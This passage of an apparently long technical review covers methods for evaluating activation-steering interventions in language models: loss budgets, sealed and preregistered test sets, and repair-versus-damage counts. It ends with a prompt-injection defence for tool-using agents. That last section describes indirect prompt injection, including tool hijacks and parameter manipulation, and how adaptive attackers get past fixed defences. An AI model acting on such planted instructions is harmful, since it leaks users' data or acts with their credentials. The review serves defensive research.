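The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a text). Raj chose the layer where steering worked best in both directions, without looking at capability. At that layer, a dose α was acceptable only if

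min L(α) ≥ −ε

where L is the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy on a benchmark, the minimum is over the three benchmarks, and ε is the loss budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Suppose that the lower bounds are −0.8, −1.4 and −2.1 points. The worst of them decides, so the dose fits the budgets of 3 and 5 points but not the budget of 1. Among the acceptable doses, Raj took the one with the largest effect on the behaviour. If no dose both helped and fitted the budget, the choice was α = 0.

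Raj then froze the layer and dose and tested them on the new data. A setting passed only if its effect on the behaviour was clearly above zero and it again met the loss budget on all three benchmarks. If a setting failed, Raj did not choose another, because a second attempt would have turned the confirmation data into selection data. If each bad setting had a 30 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one pass in three independent attempts would be 66 per cent. Others can check that a developer followed such a rule if the test data are locked away or the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the configuration in advance.

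Selection barely inflated the behavioural effects. Across the 109 settings with a non-zero dose, the rank correlation between the gains in selection and on the new examples was 0.945. The average gain was 12.5 percentage points in selection and 12.4 in the final test.

The invented search had a bias of 12 points, but its settings had no effect and its scores were independent. Raj's settings had large real effects, and neighbouring doses gave similar results. Raj also measured changes in the probability of an answer on the same questions, which is less noisy than counting right and wrong answers. The loss budget often ruled out the dose with the highest behavioural score, so the frozen dose was not always the one that scored highest.

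Capability was a different matter. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction for each budget.

| Loss budget | Steered settings chosen | Behavioural effect confirmed | Loss budget met again | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

All of these settings had met their budgets on the selection data. A developer who reported only those results at the 3-point budget would have claimed 55 successes, but 15 of them failed the frozen test. Raising the budget to 5 points added only three settings that passed the frozen test.

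A harmless setting can easily fail a 1-point budget, so the low survival rate at 1 point does not show that most of these settings damaged the model. Suppose a harmless setting changes the answers to 5 per cent of 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse. The standard error of the change in accuracy is about 0.6 points, so the lower confidence bound is about a point below the measured change. The setting has roughly an even chance of meeting a 1-point budget on one benchmark, and about a one in eight chance of meeting it on all three. If it passes selection, it does so mostly through luck and will probably fail when tested again. With a 3-point budget, it would almost always pass both times. Raj also warns that failures at 1 point may reflect the wide confidence intervals rather than real damage. A developer who wants to promise a loss of no more than 1 point therefore needs many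 more than 1,500 questions per benchmark.

### Failures outside the frozen test

Raj then ran further tests on the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, again without changing layers or doses. The tests revealed problems that more questions of the original kind could not have shown.

Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points. None of the three benchmarks in the loss budget tests this kind of multi-step calculation. The GSM8K sample had only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one setting. Perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, also rose by an average of 6.6 per cent, with the largest increases at high doses.

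Many of the behavioural effects weakened when the subject changed. The sycophancy data contain questions about language-technology research and politics. Raj built new directions from each subject and tested them on the other, keeping the layers and doses unchanged. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases and was statistically clear in 9. Directions that had clearly worked on their own subject kept a median of 46.5 per cent of their effect on the other. In Llama 2, a direction built from the research questions reduced sycophancy by 13.2 points on new research questions but by only 0.8 on political ones. The original sycophancy test mixed both subjects, as the construction data did, so it could not measure how much of an effect would remain on an unfamiliar subject.

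The most serious failures occurred in free-text answers. The hallucination vector had the same effect whether it was added or subtracted, and the refusal vector worked in only one direction. When Raj subtracted the refusal vector, the judge's average refusal rating fell from 2.62 to 2.25 out of 4, as intended, but when Raj added it, the rating also fell slightly, to 2.51. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice results might have used this vector to make a model refuse more and achieved nothing. These averages come from 24 prompts per behaviour in each model, and no human checked the judge's ratings.

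Llama 3.1 was still producing text after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts with the refusal vector subtracted, and on 5 of 24 with the hallucination vector added. Raj excluded these prompts before the judge rated the replies, so the averages do not include these failures. The multiple-choice test could not have revealed them either, because the model does not write replies in it.

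## Sealed test sets that are opened once

Raj ruled out choosing a second setting after the final test, but readers have to trust that nobody looked at the test data earlier. A sealed set makes it easier to check whether anyone did, because the test data stay locked during development and a log records when they are opened. Researchers usually combine the seal with preregistration, a dated document that states the hypothesis, the analysis and the pass criteria before any results exist.

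### From building the set to retiring it

Suppose that a developer has built a vector against over-refusal and wants to show that it does not make the model comply with more harmful requests. A sealed test would go as follows:

1. Collect harmful and harmless test requests, group those with the same aim, and drop every group that also occurs in the development data.
2. Give the set to someone who does not work on the intervention, and restrict who can read it.
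3. Fix everything that could affect the result: the model version, the direction, layer, dose and gate, the code, the controls, the judge, the rules for excluding data, and the pass criteria.
4. Compute a hash of each of these files and of the test set, and publish the hashes.
5. Rehearse the run on development data, and check every file against its hash without reading the test set.
6. Log who opens the set, and when.
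7. Run the steered model, the unsteered model and all the controls once.
8. Publish the verdict on every criterion, whether or not the intervention passed.
9. Retire the set. From now on, it counts as development data.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing the dose from 0.5 to 0.6 in a configuration file produces a completely different hash. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute its hash and confirm that the file has not changed since the developer published the original hash. The hash does not show who has read the file.

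*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026), a position paper, proposes a similar procedure for a public exam of language models. The organisers would bar people who write test problems from entering a model in the same round, and would publish a hash of the encrypted problems. If they found a scoring bug during the exam, they would disclose it, fix it and rerun every entry. A rule written in advance would settle which crashes allow a second attempt.

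Publishing every verdict matters because a developer with several candidates could otherwise test them all and announce only the best. Cruz and Aji cite evidence that companies tried up to 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing one.

A developer who expects to build further versions can keep another set in reserve. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, created a benchmark for conflicts between a model's knowledge and the documents it retrieves. They ran all their experiments on the benchmark's training split and left the 4,028 test questions unused.

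### A seal in code and a separate lock for the answers

Modgil (2026) used software to enforce part of the seal in *Readable Is Not Steerable*. The paper covers small networks that process simulated fluid flow, not language models, but it also compares reading a property from activations with controlling it. In two of the three preregistered studies, the data-loading code opened a sealed set only if the frozen evaluation script had set a flag and the preregistration was on record and unmodified. Modgil also recorded a hash of every trained network before opening the set. In the first study, only the written protocol protected the test data.

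| Hypothesis | What the preregistration required | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network trained to predict the flow represents physical quantities better than an untrained one | Three criteria | Failed all three | Not supported |
| Networks that draw the flow make its swirling strength prominent in their activations, and a common training penalty reduces this | Among other things, a drop of at least 0.20 in two types of network | 0.34 and 0.15 | Partially supported |
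| A new design provides directions that control the flow's overall strength and its pattern | Both directions work in at least 4 of 5 newly trained networks | 3 of 5 | Partially supported |

The first study shows why the exact criteria have to be recorded in advance. The trained network improved enough on three of five quantities, the required number, but a measure of vortex structure had to be among the three, and it was not. Without that requirement, the verdict would have been "partially supported", but a control network trained on invented, non-physical dynamics would also have passed. A researcher who wrote the rule after seeing the scores could easily have left the requirement out.

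In the second study, the networks from the exploratory phase would have passed on the same sealed data, with a drop of 0.26 compared with 0.15 for the newly trained networks. The random training runs used in exploration had become development data. Likewise, in steering, a sealed test of one frozen vector supports a claim only about that vector. Showing that a method reliably produces good vectors requires testing several new ones built after the method is fixed.

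The third study had 3 successes out of 5, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. One of those successes may have depended on a correction to the network's output. Modgil did not reopen the sealed data to check, and used exploratory data even for the figures.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave the model Gemma 4 31B small route puzzles with two possible first moves and tested whether the activations just before the model's choice contain information about the route it does not take. Sion trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, on 4,800 puzzles and sealed another 4,800 for the test, with the answers locked away separately.

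On validation puzzles, the probe was right about both puzzles in only 3 per cent of matched pairs. A simple method that used features of the text and the model's choice was right about both in 16 per cent. Sion left the probe unchanged and went ahead with the test.

Sion first recorded the model's activations on all the test puzzles and stored them apart from the answers. After checking the hashes, Sion combined the activations and answers in a single 30-second run. The separation helps because recording activations is slow and can go wrong. The first attempt crashed at start-up because of a wrong file path, and Sion could repeat it without learning anything about the result. A developer testing a vector could likewise generate all the replies, check that none are missing, and only then pass them to the judge.

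Under Sion's preregistration, the result could count as a pass, a fail or insufficient. It would have been insufficient with fewer than 180 usable pairs or fewer than 100 puzzle families. The test yielded 293 pairs, and the probe clearly failed, with 2.0 per cent correct against 19.5 per cent for the simple method.

### Counting where each changed decision ends up

In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, a September preprint, Li and Li (2026) ran sealed tests of activation interventions in language models, using a procedure they call SAKIKO. They studied how a model chooses its next action, so their work illustrates the method but is not evidence about harmful requests. Neither Modgil nor Sion tested an intervention on harmful requests either.

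The data come from When2Call, a benchmark with 3,652 requests. For each request, the model can call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or say that it cannot help. Li and Li have the model score four prepared replies and count the highest-scoring one as its decision.

With four options, steering can move the model from one wrong decision to another. Suppose a user asks about the status of a flight, and the model's only tool searches for flights. The model should decline, but it calls the tool. Steering repairs the decision only if it makes the model decline, because asking for the flight number would also be an error.

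The intervention's gate is a linear classifier that uses the activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model is about to make a particular error. If the classifier predicts the error, the model processes the prompt again with a vector added at an earlier layer.

Before designing the sealed tests, Li and Li tried such interventions on four other models. In Phi-3.5-mini, the gate fired on 293 test decisions.

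| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 107 |
| Wrong | The same error | 47 |
| Wrong | A different error | 46 |
| Correct | Still correct | 41 |
| Correct | Wrong | 52 |

The intervention repaired 107 decisions and broke 52, a net gain of 55 decisions, or 10 percentage points of accuracy on the 548 test requests. An intervention that repaired 55 decisions and broke none would have the same net gain. When the gate fired on a correct decision, this intervention broke it 56 per cent of the time (52 of 93). Making the gate stricter did not help, since the intervention still broke more than half of the correct decisions it touched when the gate fired only at a confidence of 90 per cent.

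Across five runs with different random seeds, and in some cases different thresholds and doses, the net gain stayed between 53 and 67, but the number of broken decisions ranged from 16 to 52. A stable net gain is therefore weak evidence of how much damage an intervention does.

### Ten conditions and three models

For the sealed tests, Li and Li concentrated on one error, calling a tool when the right action is to decline. They used two measures of repair:

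hit rate = A / (A + O)

target gain = (A − O) / N

Here A is the number of errors steering repaired, O is the number it turned into a different error, and N is the number of errors of this type in the test. Qwen3-8B made 87 such errors. The gate missed 15 of them. Of the other 72, steering repaired 38, turned 14 into a different error and left 20 unchanged. The hit rate is 38/52 = 0.731, and the target gain is 24/87 = 0.276.

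Li and Li wrote down ten conditions before the first sealed test and applied them unchanged to all three models. A model had to meet all ten to pass. The limits in the table are the ends of 95 per cent intervals, which they calculated by resampling the test cases 10,000 times.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 errors of this type | 87 | 124 | 96 |
| A zero-dose run changes nothing | Met | Met | Met |
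| No technical failure in the run | Met | Met | Met |
| p of at most 0.05 against random directions | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Target gain above 0 | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.073 |
| Lower limit of target gain above 0 | 0.115 | **−0.048** | **−0.031** |
| Hit rate above 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.578 | 0.630 |
| Lower limit of hit rate above 0.50 | 0.604 | **0.456** | **0.444** |
| At most 5% of all correct decisions broken | Met | Met | Met |
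| Upper limit of that share at most 5% | Met | Met | Met |
| Verdict | Admitted | Declined | Declined |

The figures in bold missed their threshold. The 59 random directions had the same strength and gate as the real one. None reached the real direction's target gain in any model, so the rank test gives a p-value of 0.017, the lowest possible with 59 draws. The best random direction had a target gain of 0.023 in Qwen3-8B and 0 in the other two models.

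In Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B, the direction had a clear effect that random directions did not have, and every estimate was on the right side of its threshold. But the samples were too small to rule out that steering produced as many new errors as repairs. Li and Li therefore treat a declined claim as lacking evidence, not as proof that the intervention fails. If net gain had been the only measure, the two Qwen models would have looked alike, with net gains of 40 and 39 decisions.

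The conditions are less demanding than they appear. The target gain is above zero exactly when the hit rate is above 0.50, so those two conditions are equivalent. The last condition is always met when steering breaks no decisions in the test, because resampling cases that contain no failures cannot produce one. This happened with Qwen3-8B, but an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 1.4 per cent for that model, so it would have passed anyway.

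Li and Li also planned to test Qwen3.5-9B, which had the highest accuracy before steering. They needed at least 30 examples of the model correctly declining but found only 29, so they stopped before any intervention and never opened the test set for this model. The cut-off of 30 is somewhat arbitrary, and the model met it in 57 per cent of the 30 other ways they later divided the data. But waiving the rule for one missing example would have given readers reason to doubt the study's other rules.

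The preregistration also limited what Li and Li could claim. They could not drop a condition after the run or use a good result on a secondary measure to make up for a failed test. They also compared steering with a simpler method, which adds a fixed amount to the scores of the four replies and leaves the activations unchanged. If the simpler method did as well, they could not claim that steering achieves something it cannot. Steering had the higher target gain in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the simpler method did in Qwen3-4B. Li and Li do not claim that either method is better.

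They logged one deviation from a single uninterrupted run. The first run on Qwen3-4B stopped before completing all the comparisons. They declared it void before looking at any results, kept its record and started over.

### How the denominator changes the verdict

The two conditions on damage divide the number of broken decisions by all decisions that were correct before steering. A gate that seldom fires leaves most of these decisions untouched, so the rate is low. Dividing by only the correct decisions that the gate touched gives a higher rate.

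| Model | Touched decisions broken | Rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (not sealed) | 52 of 93 | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 6 | 0% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 of 50 | 2% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 of 11 | 9% | 36% |

No upper limit is below 5 per cent. If the conditions had used this denominator, Li and Li would not have made the claim for Qwen3-8B either. The model broke none of its 211 correct decisions, but the gate fired on only six of them, which is too few to show that steering is safe when the gate fires by mistake. Li and Li point this out. They reported both denominators but kept the original one for the conditions because the preregistration had fixed it.

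The damage rate among all correct decisions estimates how often users would see damage, as long as their requests resemble the test. The rate among touched decisions matters more if the mix of requests changes. Suppose a gate fires on 20 of 1,000 harmless requests and steering spoils 10 of those 20, for an overall damage rate of 1 per cent. If another group of users triggers the gate ten times as often, and steering still spoils half of the requests it touches, the overall rate rises to 10 per cent.

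The denominator also affects how effective an intervention looks. Gemma-2-9B has a higher hit rate than Qwen3-4B (0.63 against 0.58), but its rate covers only the 27 errors that changed. Steering repaired 17 of Gemma-2-9B's 96 errors, or 18 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in Qwen3-4B. The hit rate alone favours a gate that acts only on easy cases, so Li and Li recommend that future tests also set a minimum for the share of all errors repaired.

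### How many cases a verdict needs

If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n, hence the 3 per cent limit for 100 refusals out of 100. To claim a failure rate below 1 per cent, a developer needs 299 trials without a failure. If 100 harmful requests have only 30 different aims, and requests with the same aim always get the same response, there are really 30 trials and the limit is 9.5 per cent.

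Each failure raises the number of trials needed. To show a failure rate below 5 per cent, a developer needs 59 trials with no failures, 93 with one, 124 with two and 153 with three.

Showing that a rate is above a threshold takes more cases when the rate is closer to the threshold. Li and Li calculated how many changed errors they would need for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the hit rate is above 0.50.

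| True hit rate | Changed errors needed |
|---|---|
| 0.73 | 30 |
| 0.63 | 93 |
| 0.60 | 158 |
| 0.58 | 245 |
| 0.55 | 620 |

Halving the hit rate's distance from 0.50 roughly quadruples the number of changed errors needed. Qwen3-8B had 52 changed errors, more than the 30 it needed. Gemma-2-9B had 27 and would have needed about 93, and Qwen3-4B had 64 and would have needed about 245. In Qwen3-4B, 64 of the 548 test requests led to a changed error, so reaching 245 would take about 2,100 requests. Even then, the model might not pass, because its true hit rate could be lower than the 0.58 measured in the test.

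For the over-refusal vector, the relevant quantity is how much steering adds to the attack success rate. Suppose that the developer requires the upper limit of this increase, at 95 per cent confidence, to be below 5 percentage points. Suppose also that the vector is harmless on average but changes the outcome on 10 per cent of requests, half in each direction. With 100 requests, the measured increase has a standard error of

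√(0.10 / 100) = 0.032

or 3.2 points, which puts the upper limit about 5.2 points above the measured increase. The vector would fail about half the time although it does no harm on average. An 80 per cent chance of passing requires about 250 independent requests. JailbreakBench is too small for this test.

The criteria should therefore treat insufficient evidence as a separate outcome, as Sion's did. In this example, the vector passes if the whole interval for the increase lies below 5 points and fails if it all lies above. If the interval includes 5 points, the evidence is insufficient, and the developer needs a larger set of new requests. Adding requests one by one until the vector passes would bring back the selection bias that the seal is meant to prevent.

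### What a seal cannot repair

A sealed test set can still omit important cases. If it contains only plain harmful requests in English, a developer can't tell from a pass how well the intervention works on jailbreaks or in other languages. SAKIKO's sealed results cover one type of error on one benchmark. The benchmark's creators generated its labels automatically, and Li and Li did not check them by hand.

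Sealing a test set does not fix a poor measurement either. After the failed test, Sion found that the probe's way of representing the possible answers could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt. The probe's failure is therefore weak evidence about what the model represents. Wrong labels can also hide real differences between models. Cruz and Aji describe a corrected version of the maths benchmark GSM8K on which Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models had made the same number of errors on the original.

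Sealing the test set keeps it from the developer, but if the requests in it are public, the model may have seen them in its original training. Cruz and Aji cite GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to resemble GSM8K, on which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13 per cent. In a steering test, the steered and unsteered models share the same training, so part of the advantage from having seen the requests cancels out when the two are compared. But a model may refuse a familiar harmful request more firmly than a new one, and steering would then look safer than it is. Only requests written after the model's training, and kept private, avoid this problem.

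Sealing a test set also cannot undo choices that a developer made after seeing similar data. Li and Li describe a single split of When2Call for all seven models they steered, so they had apparently seen how the four earlier models behaved on the test requests before they wrote the ten conditions. They also derived the layers for the new models from their set-up for Qwen2.5-7B, and chose the type of error partly by how steering compared with the simpler method on development data. The resulting bias is probably small, since each model makes its own errors and two of the three claims failed anyway, but testing on new requests would have removed the doubt.

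Modgil, Sion, and Li and Li each controlled access to their own sealed test sets. Code and logs prevent accidental access and leave a record, but as Sion acknowledges, they cannot stop a determined researcher with full control of the files. Cruz and Aji's exam avoids this problem because the organisers hold the test and run the frozen entries themselves.

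## A one-pass test of a prompt-injection defence, and attackers who adapt

*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026), a September preprint from Microsoft, describes an activation intervention from its first fit to a single prespecified run on held-out attacks. The intervention defends AI agents, models that can call tools, against indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. According to Microsoft (2025), the model may mistake this material for instructions, then leak the user's data or act with the user's credentials.

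Russinovich distinguishes two forms of the attack. In a tool hijack, the agent makes a tool call the user never asked for, such as forwarding private emails. In parameter manipulation, the agent calls the right tool but with a value the attacker supplied, such as the wrong account number.

The intervention subtracts a direction from every token of a tool's output while the model reads it:

h' = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

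Here d is the direction scaled to length one, σ is the standard deviation of the fitting activations along d, and α is the dose. The fraction restores the activation's original length. If h is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and ασ is 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and rescaling gives (0, 5). The intervention has no gate, so it also changes activations on harmless tool output. It never directly changes activations on the user's request or on the text the model writes.

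### The five-step recipe

Russinovich repeated the same procedure for five open models of 8 to 106 billion parameters:

1. Put commands into tool output, vary how much authority they claim, and record which ones the model follows.
2. Compute the difference-of-means direction from resisted to followed commands.
3. Rank the candidate directions by two measures. A direction should come out similar when fitted on different parts of the data (cosine similarity of about 0.70), and it should separate followed from resisted commands at a level of authority left out of the fit (AUROC of about 0.65).
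4. On new attacked episodes, check that subtracting the direction makes attacks less successful and adding it makes them more successful.
5. Refit the direction on all the contrast data except one level of authority, then fix the layers and the dose.

The withheld level guards against directions that pass the screening merely by detecting official wording, which could happen if a model tends to follow official-sounding commands. All commands within a single level claim the same authority, so detecting official wording would not help there. Only the final vector for Llama-3.1-8B followed the rule in step 5. The other four predate the rule, although a new vector for gpt-oss-20b that followed it performed about as well as the old one.

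Step 4 eliminated directions that could detect attacks but not control them. Adding the surviving direction raised attack success from 13.5 to 55.8 per cent in Llama and from 62 to 83 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air. Gemma-4-31B already followed every injected command in this test, so it was only possible to test whether the intervention could lower the rate.

Zhang, Lee and Park (2026), in the forum post *Steering role confusion*, steered gpt-oss-20b with a vector for whether text seems to come from the user or from a tool, and also found effects in both directions. Attack success rose from almost 0 to nearly 80 per cent in one setting and fell to almost 0 in another. They used 50 runs per dose and did not test whether the steered model could still do its job.

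### A guard against models that stop acting

A crude filter that limited the tools available to gpt-oss-20b stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 10.9 per cent as many ordinary tasks as before. Russinovich's capability guard rejects such defences because the defended model fails to act in a larger share of cases than the undefended model does without an attack. On one set of tool logs, gpt-oss-20b passed because it took no action in 11.5 per cent of defended cases, compared with 17.7 per cent of unattacked ones.

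The defence cannot fail this guard when the undefended model always acts, because Russinovich calculates no ratio in that case and set no other limit in advance. This happened on two of the four test sets for gpt-oss-20b. The defended model's highest rate of inaction on those sets was 5.8 per cent (3 of 52 cases), and Russinovich read all three cases and found no refusals of the user's task. A fixed limit, such as five percentage points above the undefended rate, would have covered these sets too.

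The guard also cannot detect an agent that acts but does the work badly, so benign tasks are needed too. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* supplements such measures with a reading of replies from a Qwen3-8B model, and reports that steering often worked by making the attack less salient rather than by making the model refuse more.

### Fitting on attacks and measuring cost on benign tasks

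*CounterSteer* derives its direction from attacked episodes, then uses benign tasks to measure how much the defence degrades performance and to rule out doses that degrade it too much. This reverses the roles that harmful and harmless data had for the compliance vector in *Steering Externalities*. As with *STR*, a good test result is therefore evidence of protection against new attacks, not of transfer from harmless data.

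How well the tests measure protection against new attacks depends on how new the test attacks are. For Gemma, the test had new web pages, attack wordings and ways of claiming authority. One of the test sets for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B had new cases but reused attack templates from the fitting data. In another set, 12 of 52 cases differed from a development template only by letter case or a single space. Leaving these out raises Qwen's attack success rate from 17.3 to 20.0 per cent.

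Russinovich also discloses how much he tried during development. Many of the counts are minimums, because he recorded some early work only in summary.

| Model | Directions | Sets of layers | Doses | Blends and other variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 or more | 2 or more | 16 or more | 20 or more |
| Qwen3-30B | 5 | 2 | 11 or more | 2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1, plus probe directions | 3 | 8 | 0 |
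| GLM-4.5-Air | 5 or more | 2 | 6 or more | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 4 | 9 or more | 0 |

He names three decisions that relied on his own judgement, apart from the search over layers and doses. For gpt-oss-20b, he blended the main direction with one that separates user text from tool text. Before computing a direction, he removed differences between the actions that attackers requested, a step that later became the default. He kept GLM's direction because it passed the later tests, even though its similarity across parts of the data was only 0.31 to 0.33, far below the reference value of 0.70. So the recipe was least automatic for gpt-oss-20b, while the Llama run followed the finished procedure from start to finish in a day.

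### Held-out results in five models

Before the test runs, Russinovich fixed the configurations and hypotheses in files that were hashed but had no outside timestamp. The attack success rates come from one run of each configuration on held-out cases. AgentDojo is a public benchmark in which agents carry out tasks over several steps. For AgentDojo, the table gives the share of 180 attacked cases in which the attacker's task succeeded. The last column gives the number of benign AgentDojo tasks completed with the defence, relative to the number completed without it. All figures are percentages.

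| Model | Attack success, undefended | Defended | AgentDojo, undefended | Defended | Benign tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98 | 0–13.5 | 47.5 | 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100 | 0–17.3 | 48.9 | 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96 | 0–3.8 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81 | 1.9 | 22.2 | 5.6 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100 |

The reductions are large, and four of the models had high attack success rates to begin with. The evidence for Llama is weaker, because the number of successful held-out attacks fell from 11 to 2 out of 52.

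The ranges also leave out two poor results in the paper's appendix. All the parameter attacks on web pages succeeded against Llama, and Russinovich found no workable dose against them. In a longer, multi-turn test of tool hijacking, the defence lowered GLM's rate only from 94.8 to 78.1 per cent.

For two of the models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, AgentDojo is not a held-out set, because Russinovich compared doses for them on the same 180 cases. Russinovich describes one of the Qwen runs as dose selection. The held-out attack sets are therefore better evidence for these two models than the AgentDojo figures.

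The benign score of 94.4 per cent for gpt-oss-20b includes answers that differ from the expected text only in the type of space or dash. Without them, it is 85.2 per cent. AgentDojo is also a poor measure of performance on tasks in which the agent has to reason closely about what a tool returned. To measure this, Russinovich placed benchmark questions inside tool output for gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy on school maths stayed at 91.2 per cent, but it fell from 81.0 to 70.2 per cent on MMLU and from 67.2 to 52.0 per cent on a test of following instructions. An ordinary capability test would have missed these drops, because the vector does nothing when there is no tool output.

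Much of the drop in benign task completion seems to come from the size of the change rather than its direction. In an earlier AgentDojo run with a shorter output limit, the defence lowered completion by 14.5 percentage points, while two random directions of the same strength lowered it by 21.8 and 27.3. On one attack set, attacks succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time with the real direction and 19.1 per cent with a matched random one. But Russinovich drew only seven random directions for the significance test, so its p-value could not be lower than 1/8, or 0.125.

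### Development scores and held-out scores

The paper gives both scores for only some combinations of model and attack. The following are attack success rates with the defence, in per cent.

| Model and attack | Development | Held-out |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, parameter manipulation on web pages | 12.6 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, tool hijack in tool logs | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, parameter manipulation on web pages | 15.6 | 1.9 |

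None of these pairs shows the inflation that repeated tuning can cause. GLM did much better on the held-out cases, even though the undefended model was slightly more vulnerable to them than to the development cases. Selection cannot explain a difference in this direction, so the defence may happen to suit the test wordings. One of 52 attacks succeeded, but the 95 per cent interval extends to 10.1 per cent, so a developer should not count on a success rate as low as 1.9 per cent.

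Development scores can be misleading, as another version of the gpt-oss-20b defence shows. On the development data, attacks succeeded half as often against it as against the version Russinovich eventually deployed, with rates of 6.3 rather than 12.6 per cent for parameter manipulation on web pages and 3.4 rather than 6.8 per cent on AgentDojo. He then ran both versions once on held-out attacks.

| Held-out attacks | Alternative version | Deployed version |
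|---|---|---|
| Parameter manipulation, web pages | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Tool hijack, tool logs | 3.1 | 0 |
| Tool hijack, web pages | 4.2 | 0 |

Russinovich rejected the alternative, following the rule he had set in advance. The web-page tests had only 24 cases each, so the rates of 16.7 and 4.2 per cent represent four successful attacks and one. This is weak evidence that the alternative is worse, but its clear lead in development did not recur.

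The comparison also shows that "one pass" means one run per configuration. Russinovich opened the data more than once, running the alternative version, the deployed version, the later refit and two rival defences on test cases for gpt-oss-20b. He used one of these runs to choose between two versions, so its cases also served as a selection set, though choosing between only two adds little bias.

### Why a fixed test does not limit an attacker

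In the held-out test, none of 52 attempted tool hijacks on web pages succeeded against gpt-oss-20b. The 95 per cent interval for the success rate extends to 6.9 per cent, but this limit applies only to new attacks drawn in the same way as the test cases. Sealing the test set stops the developer from fitting the defence to the test attacks, but a real attacker can still try an attack, see whether it works and adapt the next one to the defence.

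Even without learning from failures, an attacker gains from repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Russinovich measured this on 18 development cases, with 24 attempts at each. A single tool-hijack attempt against the defended gpt-oss-20b succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time. With 24 attempts, the formula gives a 15.5 per cent chance of at least one success per case. The search succeeded in 3 of the 18 cases, or 16.7 per cent.

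A larger collection of fixed attacks does not solve the problem. Russinovich replayed 2,052 attacks that had succeeded in a public hacking contest, and none worked against the defended gpt-oss-20b. But only 128 of them worked on the undefended model, because contestants had designed them for other models and defences. Only those 128 help to test the defence, so the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 2.3 per cent, and this limit applies only to attackers who reuse old attacks.

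In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that revises its attacks on a defended agent based only on whether earlier ones succeeded. In their most striking example, a filter that blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini let through 28 per cent of the adaptive ones. Some of the ten defences they tested held up much better, especially ones that restrict which actions an agent may take.

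Other comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks are harder to interpret. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attack success rates against some defences were low for fixed attacks but reached up to 50 per cent for adaptive ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes a trained defence that let through less than 0.5 per cent of fixed attacks but up to 10 per cent of adaptive ones. Both studies ran their adaptive tests on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, so part of the increase comes from harder cases.

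The number of attacks in a test is also a poor measure of its breadth. In work described by Help Net Security, researchers trained one model on 7,132 successful attacks and another on 4,282. New attacks hijacked the first model in up to 19 of 40 cases and the second in up to 11, probably because many attacks in the larger collection were rewordings of one another.

### Results against adaptive attackers

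Russinovich ran the AutoDojo attacker against three of his five models for six rounds. The table gives its success rates in per cent.

| Model | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.3 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.0 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.7 | 30.7 |

The defence reduced the attacker's success by about three quarters in the first two models, but by less than a fifth in Llama. A developer who saw only Llama's held-out result, a drop from 21 to 4 per cent, would have expected much better protection. Gemma and GLM had no adaptive test, so their low held-out rates don't show how they would fare against an attacker who adapts.

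In gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo's starting attacks accounted for 14.7 points of the 17.5 per cent, and revising them added only 2.8. This suggests that such an attacker gains little by adapting to the defence, at least within six rounds. In a separate test, an attacker who had the exact vector and dose succeeded at tool hijacking in 2 of 52 cases, so the protection does not depend mainly on keeping them secret.

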